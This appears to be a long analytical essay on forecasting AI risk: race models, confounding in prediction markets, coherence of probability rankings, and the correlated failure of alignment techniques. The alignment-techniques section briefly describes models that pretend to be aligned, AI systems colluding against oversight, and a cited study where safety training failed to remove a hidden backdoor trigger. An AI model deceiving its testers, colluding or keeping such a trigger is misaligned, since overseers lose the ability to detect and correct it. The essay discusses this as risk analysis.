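Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice that a breakthrough would increase total risk. In the model, this happens only if the breakthrough helps at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. The model also assumes that safety research doesn't make higher performance affordable, but *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) points out that safety research can improve general capabilities as a side effect and so bring some dangers closer.

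Outside AI, people compensate for safety measures by taking more risks, though usually only in part. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers were more aggressive after seat belts became compulsory, which offset some of the protection. Competition, which most drivers don't face, could make the effect stronger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. An experimental game is weak evidence about AI companies, but it suggests that making safety cheaper may have little effect on a company that is behind.

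### Rivals that can respond to each other

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model is static, so it omits how rivals observe and respond to one another over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) include these responses in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutions, rises at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the leading firm is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time.

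In the simplest version, disasters occur at a constant rate λ above the threshold and never below it. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β. There are three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and they can't sustain a permanent agreement to stay at the threshold.
- If λ is between that figure and (1 − *g*)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other.
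- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, they can keep pace with safety, and a race at full speed whatever happens is no longer stable.

With α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.45, the lower limit is 0.5 if safety advances at half of full speed, and the firms race. If safety research speeds up to 0.8 of full speed, the limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so the firms can stay level with the threshold and run no risk.

Now suppose researchers also find a way to make it less dangerous to go above the threshold, and λ falls from 0.45 to 0.15. That is below 0.2, so the firms race again. The chance of disaster over five units of time rises from zero to 1 − e^(−0.15 × 5), or about 53%. Alignment progress can therefore favour restraint if it raises the level of capability that developers can reach safely, or favour racing if it only makes exceeding that level less dangerous.

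Such a sharp reversal is unlikely in reality because it requires both firms to know the danger and agree about it. The difference between the two kinds of progress is more believable, because a company that thinks it could contain a misbehaving system has less reason to avoid building one.

Evaluations reveal what each side can do, and the two race models also differ on whether that makes a race safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, it raises the risk. With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows any team's capability and 67% if everyone knows them all, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder, since a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival notices. Their model is probably the better guide when companies or states can watch each other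 for years and change course.

### Safety methods that only careful companies adopt

New safety methods could also change which companies are ahead. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that without regulation, cautious companies would adopt more of these methods than reckless companies would, and the extra work would make them fall behind. More capable companies tend to advance faster, so the gap would grow, and the most powerful systems would come from the companies most likely to cause a catastrophe.

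Its author thinks the weakest premise may be that caution slows a company down. Some customers pay for safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) gives the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are capable and safe. But it finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers don't reliably improve safety when their competitors are nearly as safety-conscious.

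A rule that covers only some companies may not solve the problem either. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models companies that build general-purpose AI and others that adapt it for particular uses. In the model, weak safety standards can backfire if they apply only to the companies that adapt the AI, while suitable standards for both groups improve safety and performance. If international competition works similarly, a treaty that made every developer use the best available safety methods would make alignment research more valuable. The treaty and the research could then be complements even if nobody misused AI.

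## Shared causes and shared failures

A third factor can cause two developments that don't affect each other. Rising AI capability, for example, may have led to both the attack on Hugging Face and the calls for restraint that followed. A third factor can also cause both a development and a safe outcome. Treaties might be common in safe futures only because governments that sign treaties also handle AI carefully in other ways.

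### A treaty that is only a sign of safety

Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments take the risk seriously with probability 0.2. If they do, a treaty has probability 0.6 and a safe outcome 0.7. If they don't, the figures are 0.05 and 0.3. The treaty itself does nothing. (Perhaps serious governments also force companies to secure their models, and that is what protects people.) Out of 1,000 futures:

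| | With a treaty | Safe ones among these | Without a treaty | Safe ones among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious governments | 120 | 84 | 80 | 56 |
| Other governments | 40 | 12 | 760 | 228 |
| Total | 160 | 96 | 840 | 284 |

P(S|treaty) = 96/160 = 0.60

P(S|no treaty) = 284/840 ≈ 0.34

The gap is 26 percentage points, even though the treaty has no effect. It exists because three quarters of the futures with a treaty have serious governments, compared with fewer than a tenth of those without one. A treaty is therefore still a good sign that humanity will be safe, but persuading reluctant governments to sign one would not make anyone safer.

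To find the treaty's effect, a forecaster has to compare futures with the same kind of government. Whether or not there is a treaty, 70% of futures with serious governments are safe, and 30% of futures with other governments are. Statisticians write P(S|do(T)) for the chance of a safe outcome if someone imposed a treaty regardless of the kind of government. Here it is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38, the same as the chance if someone ruled a treaty out.

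A gap like this can even have the wrong sign. If the treaty lowered the chance of safety by 10 percentage points under both kinds of government, 50% of the futures with a treaty would still end safely, compared with 34% of those without one.

### Whether betting markets can guide decisions

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed *futarchy*, a form of government in which people vote on what they want and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve it. The markets would use conditional bets. Marginal Revolution's *From prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* (2026) gives the example of a bet that pays $1 if the Democrats win an election after their candidate drops out, and is refunded if he stays, so a trader doesn't have to guess whether he will drop out. In the example above, similar bets on a safe outcome with and without a treaty would trade at $0.60 and $0.34,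 and a government that followed the market would sign the treaty even though it is useless.

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight objects that conditional prices are the wrong numbers for making decisions. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer and thinner and smoke less. Randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin lowers the risk of death slightly at most. Market prices conditional on a US no-fly zone over Ukraine would have the same problem. If the president declared one, traders would worry about American and Russian forces fighting, but they would also infer that he was in an aggressive mood and might do other dangerous things.

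An earlier critique, the 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, makes this point with a hypothetical example in which Kim Jong-Un's hold on power affects both whether Hillary Clinton becomes president and whether North Korea attacks the United States. Her election is then correlated with an attack but does not cause it.

Letting the market make the decision doesn't necessarily help, as Dynomight shows with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and a trader thinks there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. After a week of betting, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays $1 on each of its bets if it lands heads, and refunds the bets on the other coin. A is the better coin to flip, but the trader may do better by paying more for B. She will get her money back if other people discover that B always lands tails, because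 its price will collapse, and she will win if they discover that it always lands heads.

Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, ran this experiment and revealed the truth about B a day before betting closed. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders quickly pushed coin B up to 90%. That did no harm by itself, because everyone knew which coin was better by the time the market closed. So Dynomight proposed a harder version, in which the market is as likely on any day to close without warning as the organiser is to reveal the truth about B. If B has the higher price when the market closes, a fair price U for it satisfies

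U = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × U), so U ≈ 0.74

The first half covers a sudden close, when the bet wins with probability 0.59. The second covers a reveal, after which the bet either wins for certain or is refunded. B then costs more than A, and the organiser flips the worse coin half the time. Losing one percentage point hardly matters, but B would also be priced above a coin that landed heads 70% of the time.

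### Hanson's reply

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices are badly biased in both versions, but he blames the order of events. Traders set the prices, then new information comes out, and then somebody uses it to decide. He calls the result *decision selection bias* and says he has warned about it since 1999. For the version with a sudden close, he would hold a new market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option beside the two coins.

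In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson describes a company deciding whether to fire its chief executive. Speculators know only roughly what the company would be worth with and without him, while the people making the decision know exactly. The market can then seem to favour keeping him when the company should fire him. Hanson chose the numbers to make the bias as bad as possible, and says the problem is rare across the other cases he tried.

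His diagnosis fits the treaty example. If traders already knew that governments were serious, they would price a safe outcome at $0.70 with or without a treaty, and if they knew that governments were not serious, they would price it at $0.30 either way. The misleading gap appears only when traders have to trade before they know whether governments are serious.

Hanson therefore wants decision-makers to trade in the market themselves, or to reveal what they know, and to announce clearly when they will decide. He also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass. In the treaty example, 60% of the futures with a randomly rejected treaty would be safe, the same share as with a treaty, so the comparison would correctly show no effect. But traders would have to bet on those random rejections separately, as a reader of Hanson's post suspected. If the market grouped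 them with all the other futures without a treaty, the share of safe futures in that group would stay at about 34%.

Dynomight also offers a proof that no payout rule can fix a single market that cancels bets below some price. The payout can't depend on what would have happened in the cancelled cases, so two traders who disagree only about those cases will pay the same for a bet, even if one of them thinks the policy is much better overall. Some readers replied that this matters less when a second market covers the alternative, because a decision-maker only needs to pick the better option. Another argued that a trader whose own bid would make coin B win has no reason to overpay, because she can't assume that someone else has checked the coin. Dynomight accepts something close to this for a bidder who knows she is last, but doubts that it fixes the market as a whole.

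The Manifold article mostly sides with Hanson and compares the coin experiment to gerrymandering, a real defect that careful design can limit. It also describes a market that chose moves in rock-paper-scissors and beat a human 4–3, though its author doesn't consider this a meaningful test.

A company that makes many similar decisions could probably use Hanson's remedies. They suit a treaty much less well, because forecasters estimate its value years before anyone would sign it, while governments' attitudes can still change, and no state will decide at random whether to abandon a finished treaty. Dynomight would keep conditional markets but treat their prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to be sceptical about. That seems right for nearly all existing forecasts about treaties and AI.

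### Alignment techniques that fail together

A shared cause can also make several safety measures fail at once. Many AI companies rely on *defence in depth*, which means using several measures in the hope that at least one holds. If ten measures each fail 10% of the time, independently of the rest, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. But if they always fail together, that happens in 10% of cases, as often as a single measure would fail.

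Measures that share only some causes of failure can still be far more likely to fail together than independent ones. Suppose that one condition, with probability 5%, defeats all ten measures, and that otherwise each fails independently about 5.3% of the time. Each still fails 10% of the time overall. But the chance that all ten fail is just over 5%, about 500 million times what it would be if they were independent, and adding more measures that the same condition would defeat barely reduces it.

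Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how far this applies to seven techniques for alignment:

- *Human feedback*: people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds they like more common.
- *AI feedback*: another model does the rating, following rules that people wrote.
- *Weak-to-strong generalisation*: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, which may end up doing better than its supervisor.
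- *Debate*: two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a person picks the winner.
- *Representation engineering*: researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjust them.
- *Iterated amplification*: a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weak AI systems, then uses the results to train a stronger system.
- *Scientist AI*: developers build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

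They consider seven *failure modes*, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They judge whether each failure mode applies to each technique, based on how the technique works and on published results. For example, human feedback can fail with very capable systems because people can't rate answers they don't understand. But collusion between AI systems isn't a failure mode for human feedback, since people do the rating. The table follows their summary.

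| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't or can't bear the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
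| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour learned in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

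Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven conditions. They are also the easiest techniques to add to current models. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the techniques' common training process, in which a model learns most of its abilities from a huge body of data before developers correct its behaviour. By contrast, debate and representation engineering share only one condition, the last in the table.

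Dung and Mai's analysis is conceptual, and they measured no failure rates. Two techniques in the same row might seldom fail together, because the condition they share is rare or usually defeats only one of them. Some of the entries are also uncertain. For instance, the summary lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the discussion Dung and Mai write that it may be prone to both. There is some experimental evidence of joint failure. In a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, which Dung and Mai cite, human feedback, training on harmless and honest answers, and training against hostile prompts together failed to remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

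Dung and Mai infer that research should often favour a technique that fails in different conditions from the others over a more reliable one that fails when they do. Suppose developers already use a technique that fails 10% of the time. They could add one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first does, or one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first. Both techniques would fail together 5% of the time with the more reliable addition and 2% of the time with the less reliable one, so ranking the additions by their individual reliability would favour the wrong one.

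Dung and Mai want more work on combining debate with representation engineering, and on how behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses in the summary but would have major drawbacks, mostly because the resulting systems would be less capable. Companies in a race are unlikely to accept that, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects try these techniques, starting with Scientist AI. Besides sharing few failures, the techniques must also work together. Debate, iterated amplification and Scientist AI don't fit easily into how developers now train models.

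### How independent the survival stories are

Cappelen and colleagues first say that the challenges to each of their four survival stories are "structurally independent" of the challenges to the others, but later say that the challenges to alignment and oversight "overlap to some extent". Both rely on fallible people and equipment, which makes it hard to guarantee aligned goals or reliable detection. If AI systems and people conflict over resources or control, the systems are less likely to have harmless goals and are harder to supervise.

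The two statements are compatible if the first is about arguments. Someone who explains how rival countries could agree on a ban has not given any reason to think alignment will succeed, so an optimist has to answer each challenge separately. But the events these arguments concern can share a cause. Competition between developers makes a ban harder to agree on, and Cappelen and colleagues also expect developers who have achieved safe oversight to give some of it up for more powerful systems. Rapid growth in capability makes it harder for safety methods of any kind to keep up. The overlap therefore seems wider than their remark suggests, and anyone who uses their layered calculation has to allow for it when estimating the later layers.

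### Three causes behind the four developments

The most likely shared causes of warning shots, evaluations, treaties and alignment progress are political will, the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment. The directions of effect given below are judgements, and some could be wrong.

| | Warning shot | Good evaluations | Treaty | Alignment progress | Safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
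| More political will | Less likely | More likely | More likely | More likely | More likely |
| Faster AI progress | Probably more likely | Less likely | Unclear | Less likely | Less likely |
| Harder alignment | More likely | Less likely | More likely if people notice | Less likely | Less likely |

Governments with political will can pay for testing and research, and can make companies accept the cost of safety. Dung and Mai call political action "central" to this. Such governments would probably also prevent some accidents, though they might make companies report more of the accidents that still happen.

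Faster AI progress leaves researchers less time for safety work and probably causes more accidents, unless AI improves so suddenly that humanity can't recover from the first serious one. Its effect on the chances of a treaty is harder to judge, because faster progress frightens governments but also gives them less time to negotiate.

If alignment is hard, AI systems misbehave more often and may learn to deceive the people testing them. Governments that notice have more reason to sign a treaty. Difficulty therefore makes a treaty more likely and alignment progress less likely, while political will makes both more likely. Two forecasters could disagree about whether a treaty is a good sign for alignment because one is mostly unsure about politics and the other about the technical problem.

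A shared cause can also make a useful treaty look harmful. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that governments sign a treaty with probability 0.4 if it is hard and 0.1 if it is easy. The treaty raises the chance of a safe outcome from 0.2 to 0.4 if alignment is hard, and from 0.8 to 0.9 if it is easy, which is an average gain of 0.15. But 80% of the futures with a treaty are ones where alignment is hard, compared with 40% of those without:

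P(S|treaty) = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50

P(S|no treaty) = 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56

A forecaster who took the difference for an effect would advise governments against a treaty that makes people safer in both cases.

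## Whether a standalone ordering is incoherent

A forecaster who advised governments against a treaty that makes people safer would be wrong about the treaty's effect, but the forecaster's probabilities would not contradict one another. Calling a standalone ranking *incoherent* is a more serious charge, because it means the probabilities can't all be right, whatever the world is like.

### Bets that lose for certain

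The definition of coherence treats a probability as the price of a bet. A forecaster who gives a treaty a probability of 0.15 should be equally willing to buy or sell, for 0.15, a bet that pays 1 if there is a treaty. A conditional probability is the price of a bet that is cancelled and refunded if the condition fails. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Probabilities are coherent if no set of bets at these prices is a Dutch book.

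The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached this idea independently and at almost the same time. According to *Dutch Book Arguments* (Vineberg, 2016), Ramsey mentioned only in passing that someone who broke the rules of probability could have a book made against him, which has led to much debate about what he meant to show and whether the argument works. Much of the theory of coherence goes back to de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937).

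The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who assigns a probability of 0.51 to a claim and 0.51 to its denial. They would pay 51 cents for a $1 bet on each, or $1.02 in total, and exactly one bet will win, so they are sure to lose two cents. Christensen (1996) mentions the less obvious mistake of being more confident of P than of "P or Q". A forecaster would make this mistake by giving a treaty 15% and "a treaty or a voluntary halt" 12%.

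*Compound conditionals, Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and Frank t-norms* (Gilio and Sanfilippo, 2020) describes an equivalent test for such mistakes that doesn't require searching through every possible set of bets. The forecaster's numbers are coherent if some way of spreading probability over the possible combinations of events reproduces all of them, though the test needs extra steps when a condition has probability zero. In terms of the 100 imagined futures, this means that someone could draw up a set of futures that fits everything the forecaster says.

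### What a bare list leaves open

A list of four probabilities for a warning shot, good evaluations, a treaty and alignment success passes this test however odd the numbers are. Events are *logically independent* if every combination of them is possible, however unlikely. The four developments seem to meet this condition. A treaty without a warning shot or good evaluations has no chance in the invented model, but it isn't contradictory. For logically independent events, any list of numbers between 0 and 1 is coherent, because multiplying as though the events were also statistically independent always gives probabilities for the sixteen combinations that fit the list. The forecaster needn't believe those sixteen probabilities. An order without numbers commits the forecaster to even less, so it is coherent too.

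Lists of logically connected events can fail. The tag "Major capability limit in AI" mustn't have a higher probability than "Capability limit in AI", and answers that exclude one another mustn't add up to more than 100%. (Shares of safe outcomes can, since they overlap.)

The *Fréchet bounds* give the range that two marginal probabilities leave open for the chance of both events:

max(0, P(X) + P(Y) − 1) ≤ P(X and Y) ≤ min(P(X), P(Y))

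The probability that two events both happen is at most the probability of the less likely one. If their probabilities add up to more than 1, it is at least the excess over 1; otherwise it can be as low as 0. With a treaty at 0.15 and alignment success at 0.345, the chance of both is anywhere from 0 to 0.15. At 0, alignment never succeeds in a future with a treaty, and at 0.15 it always does. Gilio and Sanfilippo prove that such bounds are sharp for any number of logically independent events, so a forecaster who knows only the marginal probabilities can't narrow the range.

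| Chance that | Lowest | If all four were independent | In the invented model | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty and alignment success both happen | 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Alignment succeeds, given a treaty | 0 | 0.345 | 0.60 | 1 |
| All four developments happen | 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| At least one happens | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1 |

These gaps don't always matter much. If the invented model's probabilities of a treaty and of alignment success stay the same and only their overlap changes, the overall chance of a safe outcome stays between 0.376 and 0.436. It is highest when they never occur together, because a treaty doesn't help in futures where alignment succeeds anyway. So a list is a fairly good guide to the overall chance here, although it gives almost no information about whether a treaty and alignment success occur together.

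Assigning joint probabilities one pair at a time can produce an incoherent result. Probabilities of 0.4 for a warning shot, 0.5 for good evaluations and 0.345 for alignment success are coherent as a list, and any two of these events could have zero probability of occurring together. But if that were true of all three pairs, the events would be mutually exclusive, and their probabilities couldn't add up to more than 1. These add up to 1.245. Gilio and Sanfilippo show that giving every combination of three events its smallest possible probability may be incoherent, whereas multiplying the probabilities, or giving every combination its largest possible value, is always coherent.

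### Where the contradiction comes in

Most forecasters who rank these developments also have opinions about how one leads to another, and those opinions can contradict the list. Suppose a forecaster gives a warning shot a probability of 0.4 and a treaty a probability of 0.05, but also thinks a treaty would have a probability of 0.3 if a warning shot happened. These probabilities are inconsistent, because 40 of 100 futures would have a warning shot and 12 of those would have a treaty, but only 5 of the 100 could have a treaty.

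Sanfilippo, Pfeifer and Gilio (2017), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Version of Modus Ponens*, give the general rule. If P(W) = *x* and P(T|W) = *y*, then

*xy* ≤ P(T) ≤ *xy* + 1 − *x*

With the forecaster's numbers, P(T) must be between 0.12 and 0.72. The lower limit applies if a treaty never happens when there is no warning shot, and the upper limit applies if a treaty always happens in that case.

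A bettor can profit from the mistake with three bets at prices the forecaster thinks are fair. The bettor pays the forecaster 0.05 for a bet that pays 1 if there is a treaty. The bettor then sells the forecaster a bet for 0.30 that also pays 1 if there is a treaty, but is refunded if there is no warning shot. Finally, the bettor sells the forecaster 0.3 units of a bet on a warning shot at 0.4 per unit, collecting 0.12 and paying out 0.3 if a warning shot happens.

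| What happens | Bettor's gain on the treaty | Gain on the conditional bet | Gain on the warning shot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot and treaty | 0.95 | −0.70 | −0.18 | 0.07 |
| Warning shot, no treaty | −0.05 | 0.30 | −0.18 | 0.07 |
| Treaty, no warning shot | 0.95 | 0 | 0.12 | 1.07 |
| Neither | −0.05 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The bettor gains at least 0.07 whatever happens. That is exactly the gap between the forecaster's 0.05 and the lowest coherent value, 0.12.

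In the invented model, the probability of a treaty is 0.15 overall and 0.05 if there is *no* warning shot. Someone who considers treaties "on their own" may easily picture the world carrying on much as it is, without a warning shot, and report 0.05. That is the correct conditional probability, but not the overall one. A standalone list encourages this mistake because forecasters can give a treaty's probability without stating what else they are assuming.

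Coherence doesn't determine which number has to change. The forecaster could raise the chance of a treaty to at least 0.12, lower the chance of a treaty after a warning shot to 0.125 or less, or lower the chance of a warning shot to about 0.17 or less. The correction might also change the order, since raising the chance of a treaty above 0.4 would put the treaty ahead of the warning shot.

Declining to bet avoids the loss but leaves the contradiction in place, as the 100 futures show. Giving a range instead of a single probability is a better defence. Hajek, a philosopher, begins with a single price at which a person would either buy or sell a bet, but later relaxes that assumption. A forecaster might buy a bet on a treaty only at 0.05 or less and sell one only at 0.15 or more. A bettor who tried the same three bets would pay 0.15 for the first and lose 0.03 in three of the four cases. But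 the forecaster has said less, and the ranges for several developments may overlap so much that they no longer form an order.

Even a forecaster whose list is coherent can be made to lose money whatever happens if they never revise it. Suppose the forecaster corrects the chance of a treaty to 0.15, keeps 0.3 for a treaty after a warning shot, and plans to leave the treaty at 0.15 even if a warning shot happens. A bettor who knows this can sell the forecaster the conditional bet for 0.30 now and, if a warning shot comes, buy an ordinary bet on a treaty from them for 0.15. The two payouts then cancel and the bettor keeps 0.15. If the bettor also sells 0.1 units of a bet on a warning shot at 0.4, they gain 0.09 if there is a warning shot and 0.04 if there isn't.

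This argument is weaker than the previous one because the bettor must know in advance that the forecaster won't respond to the news, and the forecaster may learn other things in the meantime that justify staying at 0.15. But it limits how literally anyone can take a ranking that holds "whatever happens with the others". A forecaster who means that the treaty is equally likely with or without a warning shot is claiming that the two are independent. That claim is coherent, but it contradicts any belief that accidents make treaties more likely.

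### Likelier under different conditions

A ranking can also mislead when each number in it is coherent but the numbers rest on different assumptions. The survival estimates of Cappelen and colleagues are an example. Their four layers of protection are a *technical plateau* (scientific barriers), a *cultural plateau* (a ban), *alignment*, and *oversight* (detecting and disabling dangerous systems).

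They compare the layers to four biased coins that humanity tosses in turn until one lands heads. Humanity is lost only if all four land tails, and each probability in their table is conditional on the earlier coins landing tails.

| Layer | Strong optimist | Pessimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
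| Cultural plateau | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Alignment | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Oversight | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| AI destroys humanity | 0.0001 | 0.6561 | 0.0625 | 0.216 | 0.4788 |

The bottom row comes from multiplying the chances of failure, so disagreements compound. The strong optimist gives each layer nine times the chance that the pessimist does, and ends up thinking destruction 6,561 times less likely. (Cappelen and colleagues write that the optimist considers *survival* 6,561 times likelier, but on their figures it is only about three times likelier.)

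The table supports an argument about coherence. Someone who gives the two plateaus together at most an 80% chance leaves at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will arrive. To keep the risk of destruction below 5%, they must believe that alignment or oversight would then have at least a 75% chance of succeeding. An optimist who accepted the 80% and 5% figures but gave alignment or oversight only a 50% chance would be incoherent, because the risk of destruction would be at least 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%.

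The order is less secure than the total. Cappelen and colleagues say the alignment fan thinks alignment is more likely than oversight, oversight more likely than a cultural plateau, and a cultural plateau more likely than a technical one. Yet the 0.4 for oversight is conditional on three earlier layers failing, while the 0.2 for a cultural plateau is conditional on only one failing. Multiplying each number by the chance that the earlier layers fail gives the chance that a layer is the one that saves humanity. For oversight, this is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.144. The figures below aren't in the paper but are calculated from its numbers in this way.

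| Layer that saves humanity | Alignment fan | Moderate optimist | Cultural plateau fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Cultural plateau | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.285 |
| Alignment | 0.36 | 0.125 | 0.133 |
| Oversight | 0.144 | 0.0625 | 0.053 |
| None | 0.216 | 0.0625 | 0.479 |

Ranking the four layers by how likely each is to be what saves humanity can give a different order from ranking them by their standalone ratings. For the alignment fan, oversight falls from second place to third, below a cultural plateau. The moderate optimist rates all four layers equally, but a technical plateau is eight times as likely as oversight to be what saves humanity. The cultural plateau fan's order stays the same.

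None of these people is incoherent, because any four numbers between 0 and 1 are consistent when each is the chance that a layer works after the earlier ones have failed. The alignment fan's numbers don't settle whether oversight would work more often overall than a cultural plateau. The rule from Sanfilippo and colleagues puts the chance that oversight would work, whether or not anyone needed it, between 0.144 and 0.784, and the chance for a cultural plateau between 0.18 and 0.28. If the layers are independent, the chances are 0.4 and 0.2, and the paper's order is right, but it is wrong if oversight tends to work only when the earlier layers have failed.

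Cappelen and colleagues address this ambiguity with their example of two rescue boats. If both companies send a boat and the castaway boards the first, only the first company saved them in a narrow sense, but both did in a broad sense. They say the choice of sense doesn't affect their estimate, because the useful question is whether the second boat would come if the first didn't. That is true of the total chance of survival, but the choice can change the order, as it does for the alignment fan.

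The paper's order still has a practical use. Suppose any one of the alignment fan's numbers could be raised by ten percentage points without affecting the others. Raising alignment would lower the risk of destruction by 4.3 points, oversight by 3.6, a cultural plateau by 2.7 and a technical plateau by 2.4. So if ten points took the same effort at every layer, it would be best to work on the layers with the highest conditional probabilities, in the order Cappelen and colleagues give. The effort surely differs, and work on one layer can affect another, as when safety technology prevents an accident that would have led to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people choosing a strategy may do better to estimate the probability of doom given that strategy.

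Lists can also mix different periods. Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity survives for a few thousand years, and they rely on that time frame in their reply to Rory Svarc, who defends the alignment story. They argue that over thousands of years there is a serious risk that even nation states would cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. If oversight has a 0.1% chance of failing fatally each year, it has a 99% chance of lasting ten years but only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand. A forecaster who ranked oversight over the next decade against a ban that has to last for millennia would be comparing chances over different periods, but could do so without breaking any rule of probability.

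### When a simple order holds

Suppose a forecaster ranks developments by how much they add to the chance of a safe outcome. Each of the four has eight possible backgrounds, depending on which of the other three are present, so a full account would need 32 conditional gains. A simple order can do without most of them. If the smallest amount that X adds in any background is greater than the largest amount that Y adds in any background, then X belongs above Y whatever else happens. It also belongs there on average, whatever the chances of the other developments, because an average can't fall outside the range of the numbers that go into it. (The gains have to be real effects, not gaps that a shared cause has distorted.)

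In the invented model, the ranges are:

| Development | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment success | 0.40, with a treaty | 0.80, without one |
| Treaty | 0, if alignment succeeds | 0.40, if it doesn't |
| Warning shot | 0, if there is already a treaty | 0.16, with good evaluations |
| Good evaluations | 0, if there is already a treaty | 0.16, with a warning shot |

In this model, alignment success always ranks well above warning shots and evaluations, and it can tie with a treaty but never fall below it. A forecaster who believed the model could therefore put alignment first without considering anything else on the list. But this ranking depends on the model. In the severe case of misuse and careless rivals, alignment success would add at most 0.4 and a treaty at least 0.4, so the treaty would come first.

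An order can fail this test and still hold in every background. On Yudkowsky's S-shaped success curve, for example, the ranges of two developments' gains can overlap widely without their order changing. Suppose one development adds 3 to humanity's score on that curve and another adds 2. Adding 3 to a score of −6 raises the chance of survival by about 4.5 percentage points, while adding 2 to a score of −1 raises it by 46. But from any given starting point, adding 3 always helps more than adding 2. If developments differ only in how much they add to one common score, a standalone order of their gains is right in every background, even though no single number could describe how much each one helps.

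Dependence alone doesn't make a ranking incoherent. The order changes when a development depends on particular others. For example, the value of an accident that leads to a treaty depends on evaluations that make the treaty workable. Rankings are therefore most plausible for developments that work separately or differ greatly in scale. Solving alignment would almost certainly do more than slightly improving one test. A ranking is also more plausible when one of the developments protects against only a small danger, because this limits how much it can do. If the danger never accounts for more than two percentage points of risk, protecting against it can't reduce risk by more than that. Over a short period, such as the next few months, background conditions may also change too little to affect the order.

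The four developments as a group don't fit this description well. Warning shots and evaluations fit it least, because their order depends entirely on how likely each is. If news raised the chance of a warning shot from 0.4 to 0.7, the average gain from good evaluations would rise from 0.088 to 0.124 and overtake the warning shot's 0.10. A forecaster who then reversed the order would have been coherent both before and after the news. The old list's fault would be instability. It was right only for the probabilities the forecaster had when making it, and anyone still using it to choose between the two would choose the wrong one.

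## Forecasting methods that keep the dependence

The forecaster with the outdated list could have avoided the mistake by recording how the value of good evaluations depends on the chance of a warning shot. Forecasters have worked on ways to record such links since the 1960s. Their methods differ mainly in how many links they capture and how many judgements they require.

### A game about the future

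Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer invented *cross-impact analysis* in 1966. In *Cross-Impact Method* (1994), Gordon writes that it began with the question of whether people could base forecasts on their ideas about how future events interact. He and Helmer first turned the idea into a game called *Future*, which the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away for its 100th anniversary. Each card described an event and gave its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over to find changes to the probabilities of other events, such as a 10 percent increase for event 12 and a 15 percent decrease for event 53.

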